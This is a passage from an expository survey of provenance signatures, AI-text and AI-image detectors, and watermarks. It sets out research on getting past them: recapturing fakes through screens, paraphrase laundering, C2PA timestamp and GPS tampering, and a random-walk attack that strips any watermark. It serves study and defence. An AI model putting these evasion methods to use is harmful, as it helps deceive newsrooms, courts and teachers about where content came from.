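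These designs make it difficult to insert a fake between the sensor and the file, but someone can still put a fake in front of the lens, for example by showing it on a television. The resulting signature is valid because the sensor did record that light. Copying through the analog hole usually removes a control's signal, but in this case it adds a genuine signature to fake content.

*Scoop* (Liu, Farrukh and colleagues, 2025) calls this a recapture attack. The fake may be on a screen, a projection or a print, and may fill the whole photograph or only part of it, as when a real person stands in front of a picture of somewhere else. The paper distinguishes these attacks from harmless recaptures, such as a photograph that includes the television's frame and so misleads nobody. A close-up of a live broadcast is an attack only if somebody has faked the content to deceive viewers.

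To test whether people notice, the team explained the difference to 43 students and then showed each of them 16 photographs, half of which were of high-quality television screens. The students classified 50.15% correctly, which is no better than guessing. They were mostly young adults from one university, but there is little reason to think other viewers would do much better, especially without a warning.

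Software detectors for recaptured pictures exist. Most look for the moiré patterns that screens leave in photographs, and according to Liu and colleagues, they need training on the exact model of display. Such a detector may miss a photograph of a new television, and it has no moiré to find in a photograph of a print. Systems that protect face recognition are more mature but work only on faces. *Chimera*, another paper from the 2025 USENIX Security conference, reports a high success rate in producing signed photographs of fakes that both recapture detectors and deepfake detectors classified as real.

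### Measuring depth

Scoop, the countermeasure from Liu and colleagues, relies on a physical difference between a scene and a picture of it. A street has depth, but a television showing a street is flat. The system works in four steps:

1. As the phone takes a photograph, it measures the distance to each part of the scene with a time-of-flight sensor, which emits light and measures its return. The distances become part of the signed record.
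2. When somebody views the photograph, a neural network estimates from the picture alone how far away everything appears to be.
3. A program divides the measured scene into surfaces and compares each one with the network's estimate.
4. If the sensor measured a flat surface where the network sees depth, the program highlights that area for the viewer.

The comparison is necessary because most flat surfaces are not screens showing an image. For a real wall, the results from the sensor and the network should match, so the program has nothing to highlight.

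Liu and colleagues tested Scoop on 122 scenes, including 78 recaptures from three televisions, a projector and life-size cardboard figures. They photographed and filmed each scene with two phones.

| Phone | Recaptures flagged | Genuine scenes flagged |
|---|---|---|
| iPhone 14 Pro | 94.81% | 0.02% as published, probably about 2% |
| iPhone 14 Pro, coarser depth map | 90.91% | 17.78% |
| Samsung Galaxy S20 Plus | 74.03% | 17.78% |

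The published false-alarm rate of 0.02% can't be right. There were only 44 genuine scenes, so even if each phone's photographs and videos were counted separately, one false alarm would give a rate above 1%. The figure is probably the fraction 0.02, printed with a percent sign.

The difference matters because recaptures are presumably rare. If 10 of 10,000 signed photographs were recaptures, Scoop would flag nine or ten of them at a false-positive rate of 2%, along with about 200 genuine photographs. At 0.02%, it would flag only about two genuine ones. Liu and colleagues intend Scoop to highlight areas for a person to examine, not to decide whether a picture is trustworthy. It is also slow at present, since analysing one iPhone photograph took 69 seconds on average on a server processor.

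Scoop can't detect a recaptured document. A real contract is flat, and so is a screen showing an altered one, so the two depth maps agree. This may be the most important case for courts and insurers. A full-size three-dimensional model would also match. The phones' sensors reach only about 8 metres, so they can't measure most of a landscape.

Other sensors could help. Two lenses can measure depth, and a thermal camera could distinguish a warm person from a cardboard cutout, although the thermal sensors in current phones have low resolution at a distance. A signed time and place would expose some fakes, such as a supposed Paris street scene with coordinates in Ohio. But many pictures contain no clue to where or when they were taken, GPS doesn't work indoors, and cheap equipment can fake its signal.

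### When the record and the watermark disagree

An AI image can also acquire a misleading record without a camera. Nemecek and colleagues generated 500 images, added an invisible watermark from Meta, and attached manifests that listed an edit in a photo editor but omitted C2PA's optional field for declaring AI generation. Each image then had a cryptographically valid record of apparently human editing and a watermark that identified it as AI-made. The researchers call this conflict an Integrity Clash. A tool that checks only the manifest or only the watermark will not detect it.

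The contradiction persisted when the researchers recompressed the images, cropped them or simulated a screenshot of them before signing. They then tested a joint audit, which checks the watermark and the manifest together and flags a watermark that the manifest does not account for. The audit classified all 3,500 test images correctly.

This shows that the contradiction is possible and that checking for it is straightforward, but the perfect score is weak evidence of how the audit would perform in practice. The researchers knew which watermark to look for, whereas a newsroom would need access to every major company's detector. They also signed the manifests with their own test certificate, which isn't on C2PA's trust list, so an ordinary validator should warn that the signer is unrecognised.

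A clash can occur without anyone lying. Someone could take a screenshot of an AI image, which removes the original record, and later crop the screenshot in a program that signs its edits. The program would accurately record the crop but not the image's origin. A genuine photograph with a small AI edit could also produce a clash if a later program signed it without listing the AI tool. The audit shows that a record is incomplete, but a person still has to find out what is missing.

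The same check could expose some recaptures. If someone uses a signing camera to photograph a watermarked AI image on a television, the watermark may survive being photographed, as StegaStamp's did in tests. The file would then have both a genuine camera signature and an AI watermark. Unlike a depth sensor, this check would work on flat documents. It would miss fakes made with ordinary editing software or with an AI model that adds no watermark.

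### Weaknesses in the standard

So far, the cryptography has worked as designed. In *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media*, Golaszewski, Krawetz and colleagues (2026) looked for faults in the standard itself and concluded that it is not ready for journalism, financial disclosures or legal evidence. The team included researchers from the University of Maryland, Baltimore County, and the NSA.

Their most serious finding concerns stolen or misused keys. An issuer can revoke a certificate, but C2PA makes checking for revocation optional because of privacy concerns. Adam Horshack showed that a Nikon Z6 III could be made to sign an AI image, and Nikon revoked the camera's certificate in November 2025. Months later, one certified validator still displayed the signature as valid and another displayed it as invalid, and neither mentioned the revocation.

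Golaszewski and colleagues also found that an attacker can replace a manifest's timestamp without detection, because nothing in the signed data refers to it. An old picture could then appear to belong to a current event. Files can also stop validating as they age. An image from a pilot programme by Arizona's Secretary of State validated in January 2025 but not a year later, although the file had not changed. C2PA warns that a manifest without a timestamp stops being valid when its certificate expires, which is a serious drawback for election records that officials must keep for 22 months.

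Google's Pixel 10 Pro left a photograph's GPS location in the bytes excluded from the hash, so the researchers could change it, and a certified validator displayed the false location. The specification holds signers responsible for a location only if they include it in a signed assertion, but an ordinary user can't tell which details on the screen are signed.

C2PA certifies products through a conformance programme and presents this as assurance that the products follow the specification and meet security requirements. Golaszewski and colleagues object that the programme relies largely on what companies report about themselves and does not examine a product's source code or how it works. Some of the faults are fixable, and the researchers note that the Pixel 10 Pro and version 2.3 of the specification adopted some of their suggestions. Version 2.4, from April 2026, addressed none of their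 remaining concerns.

### The defenders' reply

In September 2025, C2PA answered earlier critics by saying that Content Credentials show only whether the record is intact and comes from a trusted signer, not whether a statement is true, and that they are "not a cure-all for misinformation". The system is voluntary and is meant to work alongside fact-checking and forensic methods. On this view, its main purpose is to let honest publishers prove where their work came from, and a liar who removes a record or never adds one has not defeated it.

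Relying on a known publisher's signature is a good answer to the screenshot problem. Readers can check photographs that a newspaper has signed, and someone who takes a screenshot of a fake cannot add the newspaper's signature. This also answers most of the Integrity Clash, since a record from an unknown signer that merely mentions an edit deserves little trust.

It is less convincing about recapture and revoked certificates, where the validator displays a positive result for a fake. An honest photojournalist's signature loses value if anyone with the same camera and a good television can produce one that looks just as reliable. In these cases, the signer's identity matters more than the camera's, because a news agency risks its reputation by signing a photograph of a screen, while a camera's certificate shows only which device took the picture.

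The reply also doesn't fit AI image labels that use the same standard, because people who want to hide an image's origin have a strong reason to discard the record. Losing the record is less serious for a publisher's own work, because a reader with a screenshot of a news photograph can look for the original on the publisher's website and check the record there. Golaszewski and colleagues suggest combining C2PA with services that direct people to the original source.

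## Can laundered content be recognised without any mark?

A provider that has kept a copy of an output can often recognise a reworded or recaptured version of it. Someone who has only the laundered copy has to judge it by its style or pixels, and passive detectors make too many mistakes for their results to be strong evidence on their own. Conversion can also change the features that a detector measures.

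### How passive detectors read text

Language models favour probable words, and likelihood-based detectors look for this habit. DetectGPT, from 2023, works in three steps:

1. A language model computes how probable the whole text is, as the sum of the log-probabilities of its words.
2. A second model changes a few words, many times over, to produce a set of slightly different versions.
3. The detector subtracts the average log-probability of these versions from that of the original.

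Most words in an AI text already have a high probability under a language model, so changing them lowers the text's probability sharply. People choose less predictable words, so changes to their texts usually lower the probability less. If an AI text has a log-probability of −600 and its altered versions average −625, its score is the difference, 25. A human text might go from −700 to −704 and score 4. Fast-DetectGPT makes much the same comparison in a single run of the model, and Binoculars compares how predictable the text is under two related models.

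A trained classifier instead learns to tell human from AI writing using labelled examples of both. One such classifier, RADAR, was trained against a paraphraser that was being trained to evade it, so that RADAR would learn to handle reworded text.

Early detectors performed poorly on paraphrased text. *Paraphrasing evades detectors of AI-generated text, but retrieval is an effective defense* (Krishna, Song and colleagues, 2023) introduced Dipper, the paraphrasing model that later tests of watermarks also used. At a 1% false-positive rate, DetectGPT detected 70.3% of texts by GPT-2 XL, but only 4.6% after Dipper's heaviest paraphrasing. It also performed poorly on some unaltered text, detecting only 14.3% of texts by the larger OPT-13B. OpenAI withdrew its own classifier in July 2023 because of low accuracy.

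### When honest writers paraphrase too

Most tests of this kind compare paraphrased AI text with untouched human text. But people also run their own writing through grammar checkers and rewriting tools. Shill and Nandi (2026), in *Attacking Only Half the Data*, therefore altered both kinds of text in an October 2026 test of nine detectors. They set each detector's threshold to flag 1% of unaltered human texts and kept it fixed. The table shows the results for five of the detectors when Dipper paraphrased both the human and AI texts.

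| Detector | AI texts flagged, unaltered | AI texts flagged, paraphrased | Human texts flagged, paraphrased |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binoculars | 74% | 68% | 14% |
| Fast-DetectGPT | 69% | 59% | 20% |
| RADAR | 24% | 21% | 3% |
| RoBERTa classifier | 23% | 19% | 7% |
| Average log-likelihood | 21% | 6% | Under 1% |

Binoculars still caught most of the AI texts, but it flagged fourteen times as many human texts as before. If everyone at the university in the earlier example used such a paraphraser, Binoculars would flag 680 of the 1,000 AI essays and 1,260 of the 9,000 human essays. About two thirds of the accusations would be wrong.

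Shill and Nandi conclude that the paraphraser leaves its own signature, which some detectors treat as a sign of AI. They also show that a one-sided test, which paraphrases only the AI texts, can hide this. AUROC, the same measure as the AUC in the watermark tests, is the probability that a random AI text scores above a random human one. When Dipper paraphrased only the AI texts, Binoculars' AUROC rose from 0.85 to 0.93, as if paraphrasing made AI text easier to detect. When Dipper paraphrased the human texts too, AUROC fell to 0.81. The one-sided figure can rise even while the detector catches fewer AI texts, because paraphrasing makes the AI texts' scores more alike. Fewer of them score low enough to look human, but fewer also exceed a threshold that 99% of human texts stay below.

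Paraphrasing every text before scoring it made Fast-DetectGPT worse at separating AI from human writing when Shill and Nandi tested it on 100 texts of each kind, with five paraphrases per text. The extra step might have helped if paraphrase makes AI text more recognisable, since someone who disguises a text can't control what the detector's own paraphraser will do to it. The average score fell from 4.56 to −0.50 for the AI texts and from −0.24 to −1.68 for the human ones, so the gap shrank from 4.80 to 1.18. AUROC fell from 0.95 to 0.81, and from 0.96 to 0.77 when the AI texts had already been through a paraphraser.

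The extra paraphrase apparently removed much of what distinguished the two groups. It also made the human texts look less like AI, which seems at odds with the main test, where the same type of detector flagged a fifth of the paraphrased human texts. A paraphrase's effect on the scores probably depends on the details of the rewriting, so it isn't safe to assume that paraphrased text will look like AI.

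Other kinds of rewording reduce detection more. Replacing about a fifth of the words with synonyms cut Binoculars' detection rate from 74% to 30%, because the substitutes were less predictable than the words the model had chosen. RADAR, which does not measure predictability, fell only from 24% to 16%. Shill and Nandi also cite Ranganath and Ramesh (2026), whose paraphraser, trained to evade detectors, cut average detection to 0.1%. Dipper was not trained to evade detectors, and Shill and Nandi ran it only once on each text in the main test, so their results describe casual paraphrase better than determined laundering.

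### Whose text did the model rewrite?

"Paraphrased" can describe an AI rewrite of either human or AI text, and a July 2026 benchmark tests the two separately. Perrone and Romano (2026), in *ARB*, started from 1,800 human-written news articles, stories and web pages. For each one, four open-weight models wrote a text on the same topic, rewrote the human original, and rewrote their own text. The table gives the share of texts flagged at a 1% false-positive rate.

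| Detector | Written by AI | AI text rewritten by the same AI | Human text rewritten by AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast-DetectGPT | 91.2% | 78.3% | 30.8% |
| Binoculars | 93.5% | 83.0% | 15.1% |
| RADAR | 66.8% | 64.6% | 12.2% |

Two older trained classifiers stayed below 3% throughout. The other three recognised AI text fairly well after a second pass through the same model, but missed most of the human texts that a model had reworded. This could be because they respond to where the content came from, or because the models changed the human texts much more than their own, with a normalised edit distance of 0.60 compared with 0.35. Perrone and Romano accept that they can't separate the two explanations. They also didn't test AI text rewritten by a different model, which is the more usual form of laundering.

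Binoculars flagged 15% of the rewritten human texts here and 14% in Shill and Nandi's test. Perrone and Romano count these as detections, while Shill and Nandi count them as false accusations. A better detector can't settle this disagreement, because it depends on which uses of AI are allowed. A school that forbids any use of AI would agree with Perrone and Romano, and one that lets students polish their own work with it would agree with Shill and Nandi.

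Detection also depends on the text's length and on which model wrote it. At its usual threshold, RADAR flagged as AI-written 61% of human texts that Shill and Nandi had cut to 50 words. In one setting, Binoculars separated ChatGPT's texts from human ones perfectly, with an AUROC of 1.000, but scored 0.430 on texts by MPT, an older model. That gap is three times the loss from the synonyms.

### A limit on every detector, and its reply

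Better detectors may not solve the problem if AI text becomes nearly indistinguishable from human text. *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?* (Sadasivan, Kumar and colleagues, 2023) makes this argument precise with the total variation distance, or TV. TV is the largest difference, across all possible sets of texts, between the probability that an AI text belongs to the set and the probability that a human text does. It is 0 if people and the AI system write every text with the same probability, and 1 if no text could come from both.

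The texts that score above a detector's threshold are one such set, so the detector's true-positive rate can exceed its false-positive rate by at most TV. If TV is 0.2, a detector that flags 1% of human texts can catch at most 21% of AI texts. At the university, that would mean 90 wrong accusations and at most 210 correct ones.

The limit on AUROC follows from this. As the false-positive rate goes from 0 to 1, the highest possible true-positive rate starts at TV, rises in a straight line to 1 and stays there. The area under that line gives the bound:

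AUROC ≤ 1/2 + TV − TV²/2

For a TV of 0.2, this is 0.5 + 0.2 − 0.02 = 0.68, compared with 0.5 for guessing. Catching 90% of AI texts with a false-positive rate of 1% requires a TV of at least 0.89.

The bound is a theorem, but the pessimistic conclusion also requires TV to shrink as models improve. Sadasivan and colleagues support this assumption with small artificial languages and estimates for the GPT-2 family. Binoculars' perfect score on ChatGPT is evidence against it, since the bound allows an AUROC of 1 only if TV is 1. The model in that test always chose its most probable next word, which makes its text unusually easy to recognise. Still, a very capable model can have a distinctive style. The pessimistic argument is stronger when someone trains a model to imitate human writing, because that directly reduces TV.

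Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection*, replied that a detector often has more than one text. If a social media account has published n posts, the relevant distance is the one between collections of n human posts and n AI posts, which grows with n:

TVₙ ≈ 1 − e^(−nI)

Here I is the Chernoff information, which measures how much each post helps distinguish the two sources. It is above zero unless the sources are identical, so TVₙ approaches 1 as the number of posts grows.

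Suppose 60% of AI posts and 40% of human posts have some feature, such as a certain sentence rhythm. One post is weak evidence of who wrote it. But in 100 independent posts, an AI account would have about 60 with the feature and a person about 40, each with a standard deviation of about 5. Flagging accounts with more than 50 would catch about 97% of the AI accounts and wrongly flag about 2% of the human ones.

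According to Chakraborty and colleagues, the number of samples needed grows with 1/TV², so if laundering halves the distance, a detector needs four times as many. Longer texts help for the same reason that more texts do, but less than the example suggests, because neighbouring sentences are not independent. *Towards Possibilities & Impossibilities of AI-generated Text Detection* (2023), a survey, similarly describes the impossibility result as too pessimistic because it ignores text length and the number of samples.

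Both results are correct but apply to different situations. A platform looking for automated accounts may have hundreds of posts from each, while a teacher usually has one essay. An account that mixes human and AI posts would be harder to identify. Both results concern the best possible detector, which would need the exact probability of every human and AI text. Real detectors only approximate this, and have even less information when the rewriting model is unknown.

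### AI images after sharing and recapture

Passive image detectors mostly look for fine traces in the pixels, and photographing a picture replaces them with traces of a real camera. Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the Gap Between Ideal and Real-world Evaluation*, measured the effect on 10,000 real and 10,000 AI images. They sent the images through messaging and social platforms two to six times. Separately, they recaptured the images by scanning a print or by photographing a print, a screen or a projection. They tested 17 detectors, most of them after further training on part of the new collection, and ten general AI models that can examine pictures. The table shows some of the results, along with results for people who looked at everyday scenes.

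| Detector | AI images caught: original | AI images caught: shared online | AI images caught: recaptured | Real images flagged: original | Real images flagged: recaptured |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DRCT | 93.5% | 92.8% | 64.3% | 4.5% | 3.8% |
| DIRE | 89.7% | 90.3% | 1.4% | 1.8% | 1.1% |
| SAFE | 98.3% | 0.9% | 2.3% | 11.8% | 1.2% |
| AIDE | 79.0% | 74.7% | 76.0% | 21.1% | 16.9% |
| GPT-4o | 96.3% | 79.4% | 69.2% | 7.3% | 23.1% |
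| People | 64.9% | 46.9% | 42.0% | 18.4% | 16.5% |

SAFE caught the most AI images in their original form but failed once they had been shared on the platforms. Its false alarms also fell, but only because it then labelled almost every image real. DIRE still worked after sharing but missed nearly every recaptured image. In a sense it was right to label these real, because they are photographs of a screen. DIRE relies on how closely a diffusion model can reconstruct an image, and a camera presumably adds texture that the model can't reproduce.

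AIDE's performance barely changed. Li and colleagues attribute this to its use of what the picture shows as well as its pixels, and a camera leaves the scene mostly intact. But from the start it flagged about one real image in five as AI-generated, which would be far too many for a newsroom. People improved quickly, catching 63% of the recaptured AI images of everyday scenes after seeing two more images of each kind.

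Li and colleagues report the four kinds of recapture together, so their results don't show whether recapture from a print hurts detection more than recapture from a screen. They didn't test screenshots. An ordinary screenshot should hurt detection less than several rounds of sharing, but SAFE's collapse suggests that some detectors might fail even on a resized screenshot.

*AI-Generated Image Detectors Exploit Global Artifacts* (2026) suggests why these detectors are so fragile. It tested them on pictures that an AI model had partly edited. Sightengine, a commercial service, classified 83% correctly after JPEG compression and 70% after blurring, and its competitor Hive stayed at 88% or higher. But accuracy fell to about 55% when the researchers restored the fine statistical detail of the original background and left the AI-made part in place. The detectors had apparently relied mostly on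 faint traces across the whole picture, which recapture changes, and little on the part that was fake.

General AI models might do better because they can look for physical mistakes, such as shadows that fall the wrong way, which remain visible in a photograph. In *Beyond Generation*, Salamon, Franqueira and Li (2026) showed such models a real face and an AI-made one together. GPT-5.2 picked out the fake 82.5% of the time on average, where guessing would give 50%. But the test used digital files and included a real face for comparison, which someone checking a suspicious picture doesn't have. GPT-4o's losses in Li and colleagues' test show that recapture can mislead this kind of model too.

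### Looking up what a provider has stored

A provider can avoid the question of style altogether by keeping its outputs and searching them. Krishna and colleagues proposed this in 2023 as a defence against their own paraphraser:

1. The provider stores every text its model produces, along with a compact description of it.
2. Someone submits a suspect text, and the provider computes the same kind of description for it.
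3. The provider finds the most similar stored text and reports a match if the similarity exceeds a threshold.

The paper tested two ways of measuring how similar a text is to stored AI answers. In one, a neural network turns each text into a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The other, an older search method called BM25, counts shared words and gives more weight to rare ones. On heavily paraphrased GPT-2 XL answers of about 300 tokens, with 3,000 stored answers and a 1% false-positive rate, BM25 detected 97.8% and the neural network 87.7%. On the same texts, green-list watermark detection caught 55.8% and DetectGPT 7.6%.

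So the better method for finding paraphrases relied on matching words, evidently because Dipper left enough names and unusual terms in place. Word matching would fail on a translation unless the provider translated it back first, but comparing meanings could in principle work across languages.

Lookup survives rewording better than a watermark does. Replacing words removes the green-list signal they carry, but a lookup can still match the text's content to a stored answer. If an essay makes the same six points as a stored answer, in the same order and with the same examples, the match is unlikely to be a coincidence, even if every sentence is different. Rewording a copy also doesn't change the original, which stays on the provider's computers.

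Krishna and colleagues point out that their method works no matter how human the text sounds, because it checks whether the model has produced that particular text before. An evader therefore can't rely on Sadasivan and colleagues' bound to defeat it.

Repeated paraphrasing weakens lookup. Sadasivan and colleagues found that lookup detected almost all AI texts after one pass through Dipper but fewer than 60% after five. In their study of text quality, people rated only 61% of the fifth-round paraphrases highly for preserving the content. Some of the missed texts therefore probably no longer had the same meaning, and it is debatable whether lookup should have found them.

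### What lookup costs

Storage is the smallest problem. Krishna and colleagues estimated that ChatGPT's output in 2023 was about a trillion tokens a month, or 5 terabytes, which would fit on a portable hard disk. OpenAI was already keeping conversations for 30 days to monitor for abuse, even for users who had opted out of saving their history. Searching a month of output would have taken 130 seconds on a laptop and much less on a provider's servers.

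False matches are more serious, because every stored text is another chance of a coincidence. If an unrelated human text matches each stored text with probability p, it matches at least one of N with probability

1 − (1 − p)^N

If 1% of human texts match something in a collection of 15 million texts, about 63% would match something in a collection of 1.5 billion at the same threshold. The provider would have to raise the threshold to reduce these false matches, and would then miss more paraphrases. Krishna and colleagues saw a smaller version of this effect when they expanded their collection from 1 million to 15 million texts. With the false-positive rate held at 1%, detection of paraphrases fell from 98.3% to 97.3% for book-style passages and from 90.0% to 80.4% for Wikipedia-style ones.

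Encyclopedia articles and student essays on the same subject contain the same facts. If thousands of people have asked a chatbot why the Roman Empire fell, an honest essay with the standard explanation may well resemble one of the answers. The problem is worst for short texts. With only the first 20 words to search for, the system found fewer than a quarter of the paraphrases, and it needed about 50 to work well. Krishna and colleagues suggest letting teachers search only the period in which students were working on the assignment, which would exclude most of the collection. They also suggest checking the model's training data, since the system could otherwise flag the Gettysburg Address as AI-generated because a model had recited it.

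A match also doesn't show who wrote the text first. Sadasivan and colleagues point out that anyone who has a student's essay can ask the chatbot to paraphrase it. The provider then stores the paraphrase, and the student's original matches it. This worked every time in their tests. A student's finished draft would also match if the student had asked the chatbot to improve it.

The privacy risk is harder to reduce. The provider has to keep what its model wrote to people about their health, work and relationships, and a stranger could submit guesses about a private matter to the search service and see which ones match. Krishna and colleagues propose giving only yes-or-no answers, limiting the number of searches and admitting only trusted users, such as teachers. They also argue that European data protection law could justify a provider in temporarily refusing requests to delete stored outputs.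 This is their own reading of the law, and it would leave users with no quick way to remove a sensitive conversation.

### Perceptual hashing of images

The equivalent for pictures is perceptual hashing. A perceptual hash is designed to change little when the picture looks much the same, whereas C2PA's cryptographic hash changes completely if one pixel changes. A simple version shrinks the picture to a grid of 8 × 8 grey squares and makes a 64-bit hash by writing a 1 for each square that is brighter than average and a 0 for each that is darker. To compare two pictures, a program counts the bits that differ between their hashes.

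Compression, blur and noise hardly affect which parts of a picture are bright, so a degraded copy might differ from the original in only a few bits, while two unrelated pictures would differ in about 32. Cropping and tilt change more bits because they move the scene across the grid, so a photograph of a screen may need straightening before it is compared.

As with text, searching a larger collection produces more false matches. If the bits behaved like fair coin flips, two unrelated pictures would differ in ten bits or fewer about once in 100 million comparisons. A search among a billion stored pictures would then produce about ten false matches. A longer hash reduces these coincidences, but it also records more detail, which a conversion can change.

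*Provenance Detection for AI-Generated Images* (2025) builds its hash from DINOv2, a neural network that summarises the objects in a picture and their arrangement. Such a hash might still match after an AI model has redrawn the picture, a process that erases many watermarks. But the more a hash depends on the scene, the more likely it is to match a different picture of the same scene. The system also uses homomorphic encryption, which lets a computer compare encrypted data without decrypting it. A search therefore need not expose the pictures, though a match still reveals that somebody generated something similar.

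*TIACam* and *NiMark* provide the best evidence that stored records can still identify content after it is photographed on a screen. Their fingerprint-like methods outscored watermarks on such photographs, but neither test searched a collection as large as a major provider would have.

All of this works only for stored outputs. One provider can't search another's records, so a teacher or journalist would have to ask each provider, as with watermarks. Nobody has a record of what people generate with open-weight models on their own computers, and anyone who wants to avoid a lookup can use such a model. *Provenance Detection for AI-Generated Images* uses a passive detector for these images. That detector would have the same difficulty with a photograph of a screen as DIRE and SAFE do.

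## Is the removal of watermarks inevitable?

Whether a watermark can always be removed depends on what the person removing it is willing to change. Under certain assumptions, someone who will accept any output of equal quality can remove every watermark. But researchers have designed watermarks that provably survive conversions that change only a limited share of the content.

### A message through a noisy channel

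A watermark is a message from the provider to its detector, and a conversion is noise on the way. Call the message M, the marked output X and the converted copy Y. A camera or a paraphraser works from X alone and has no access to M, so anything that Y reveals about M must come from X. The data processing inequality makes this exact:

I(M; Y) ≤ I(M; X)

Here *I* is the mutual information, the number of bits that one quantity reveals about another to someone with the detector's key. Neither conversion nor later processing can add information about the mark. Software that straightens a tilted photograph makes the mark easier to read but cannot restore detail that the camera lost.

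The loss need not be total. Suppose the mark consists of bits, and a conversion flips each one independently with probability p. The capacity of this channel, the largest number of bits per position that a detector can still read reliably, is

C = 1 + p log₂ p + (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p)

If p is 0.1, the capacity is about 0.53, so a 48-bit identifier needs at least about 90 positions. If p is 0.4, the capacity is about 0.029, and the identifier needs at least about 1,650. At 0.5, the received bits are unrelated to the originals, so no length is enough. A conversion that flipped every bit would do no harm, because the detector could flip them all back.

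Detecting a known mark takes fewer positions. When p is 0.4, 60% of the bits still match, and the z-test for green tokens reaches an average score of 4 at about 400 positions.

Text often has little room for a watermark. *QuantileMark* (2026) shows that a token to which the model gave probability q can carry at most −log₂ q bits of the mark, so a token that was at least 50% likely carries at most one bit. *ArcMark* (2026) calculates a capacity of about 0.28 bits per token for watermarks that leave the model's probabilities unchanged, in an idealised case with two possible tokens at each step. At that rate, a 48-bit identifier needs more than 170 tokens, even if no one rewords the text.

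### Limits on both sides

An attacker who knows the scheme can choose the conversion that does the most damage. Moulin and O'Sullivan (2003), in *Information-theoretic analysis of information hiding*, modelled this as a game. The provider adds the mark, changing the original content by at most D₁, and the attacker then changes the marked version by at most D₂ so that as few of the mark's bits as possible get through. The value of the game is the hiding capacity, the most bits per symbol that the provider can get through reliably against the best attack.

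Cohen and Lapidoth, in *The Gaussian Watermarking Game*, solved the game for content made of independent, normally distributed values with standard deviation σ, measuring changes by their mean squared size. The capacity falls to zero only when

D₂ ≥ (σ + √D₁)²

An attacker with that much freedom could replace the whole picture with uniform grey. Suppose instead that the mark is a fiftieth as strong as the picture's contrast, and the attacker adds distortion ten times as strong as the mark, which would be plainly visible. Cohen and Lapidoth's formula still gives about 0.007 bits per pixel, or about 1,100 bits in a 400 × 400 pixel picture. A real picture would probably hold fewer, because they also proved that random content of this kind is the easiest to mark.

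These limits have to hold for every item. If they hold only on average, the capacity is zero, because an attacker can destroy a few items completely, leave the rest alone and stay within the limit.

The results are encouraging about noise and compression, but they depend on measuring change symbol by symbol. Having another model redraw a picture may change most of its pixel values, and a translation changes nearly every word. Both count as very large distortions by this measure, even though the user may hardly mind them. *An Information-Theoretic Analysis of Information Hiding in Semantic Communication* (2026) extends the game to meaning and finds that hiding a message in meaning is not always better. Treating synonyms as equivalent can help the attacker as well as the provider.

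### An attack on any watermark

Zhang, Edelman and colleagues (2023), in *Watermarks in the Sand*, limited the attacker by quality instead. They distinguish weak watermarks, which only have to survive a specified set of changes, such as edits to a certain share of the words, from strong ones. A strong watermark has to survive anything that a computationally bounded attacker can do without clearly lowering the quality. They proved that strong watermarks are impossible if the attacker has two tools, which they call oracles:

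- A quality oracle scores how well an output answers the prompt.
- A perturbation oracle makes a small random change to an output, and has at least some minimum chance of keeping it as good as before.

The attack is a random walk through the possible answers. The attacker makes a random change, keeps it if the quality has not fallen, and repeats this many times.

Unmarked answers of equal quality must exist, because otherwise the detector would raise too many false alarms. If its false-positive rate is 1%, then on average over the possible keys, only about 1% of the good answers to a prompt can count as marked, which leaves the other 99% available to the attacker.

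The proof shows that a long enough walk of random changes to the text will usually end at a version the detector doesn't flag. Each change depends on the prompt, the current text and chance, but never on the secret key. If the walk mixes, the text eventually no longer depends on the starting version, just as the order of a well-shuffled deck doesn't depend on its original order. The final text is then unrelated to the key, so the detector flags it about as often as it flags any unmarked text.

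In the formal result, the attack succeeds with a probability of about (1 − f)/2, where f is the false-positive rate. If f is 10%, it succeeds about 45% of the time. The factor of one half appears because this version of the theorem covers only starting outputs of at least median quality. With stronger assumptions about the walk, the probability approaches 1 − f. The attack needs a number of proposed changes proportional to t/ε, where t is the number of steps the walk needs to mix and ε is the minimum probability that a change preserves quality.

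The attacker doesn't need the key, the detector or even the name of the scheme. Keeping the detector private, as Felten recommended for copy protection, therefore doesn't prevent this attack. The attacker also doesn't need a model as good as the watermarked one.

Zhang and colleagues tested the attack on 200-token news texts from Llama 2, a small open model. The mean z-score fell from 6.2 to 1.6 for the green list, from 8.2 to 1.5 for the fixed green list, and from 3.5 to 0.7 for a position-keyed scheme. GPT-4, which was not used in the attack, compared the altered texts with the originals, scoring +1 for a strong preference for the altered text, −1 for a strong preference for the original, and 0 otherwise. The average scores were between −0.07 and −0.09, so the attack apparently reduced quality only slightly.

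As a check, the researchers had the weaker model that proposed the changes write 40 texts by itself. GPT-4 strongly preferred the Llama text every time. So the attack produced unmarked text much better than the attacker's own model could write.

The score could hide many small losses, because a slight preference for the original counted as 0. The green list's mean of 1.6 was only just below the researchers' threshold of 1.645, which 5% of unmarked texts exceed, so a fair number of texts probably stayed above it, though far fewer would have stayed above the stricter threshold of 4. The attack also worked on two image watermarks, including Stable Signature, but Zhang and colleagues call those results preliminary because the model that altered the images was not much weaker than the models that generated them.

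### Quality is not meaning

The attack preserves the quality of an answer but not necessarily its meaning. Zhang and colleagues give the example of an essay assignment, where the attacker needs only an essay without a watermark that would get the same grade, though it may make quite different points. This is good enough for a student or someone who wants a thousand fake product reviews, but much less useful to someone who needs a particular output, such as a forged memo with certain figures or a fake photograph of a certain politician in a certain room.

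An attacker could try to solve this by counting only faithful rewordings of the original as good, but then the proof no longer works in general. The provider used the secret key to produce the original, so the set of its faithful rewordings may also depend on the key. If the mark lies in the meaning of the sentences, as in SemStamp, every faithful rewording might carry it.

This gap in the theorem does little to protect a watermark based on word choice, since most faithful paraphrases use other words. Because of the gap, the theorem doesn't rule out a watermark that survives all faithful rewording, but that doesn't mean anyone can build one.

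*CLUE-MARK* (2024) contains a shorter impossibility proof that also depends on quality. It calls a watermark perfectly robust if the detector still accepts a marked image after any change that keeps its quality, and here too the change may replace the entire picture. If nobody without the key can detect the mark, an image marked with one key is as good as an image marked with another. Replacing the first with the second therefore keeps the quality, so the first key's detector would have to accept an image that never carried its mark.

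### Whether the walk works in practice

If a prompt has only one correct answer, any change lowers the quality, so the attack fails. But a provider can't watermark that answer either, because there are no alternatives to choose from. Zhang and colleagues suggest that attackers could eventually exploit this with a capable enough model, by adding so many arbitrary conditions to a request that only one good answer remains.

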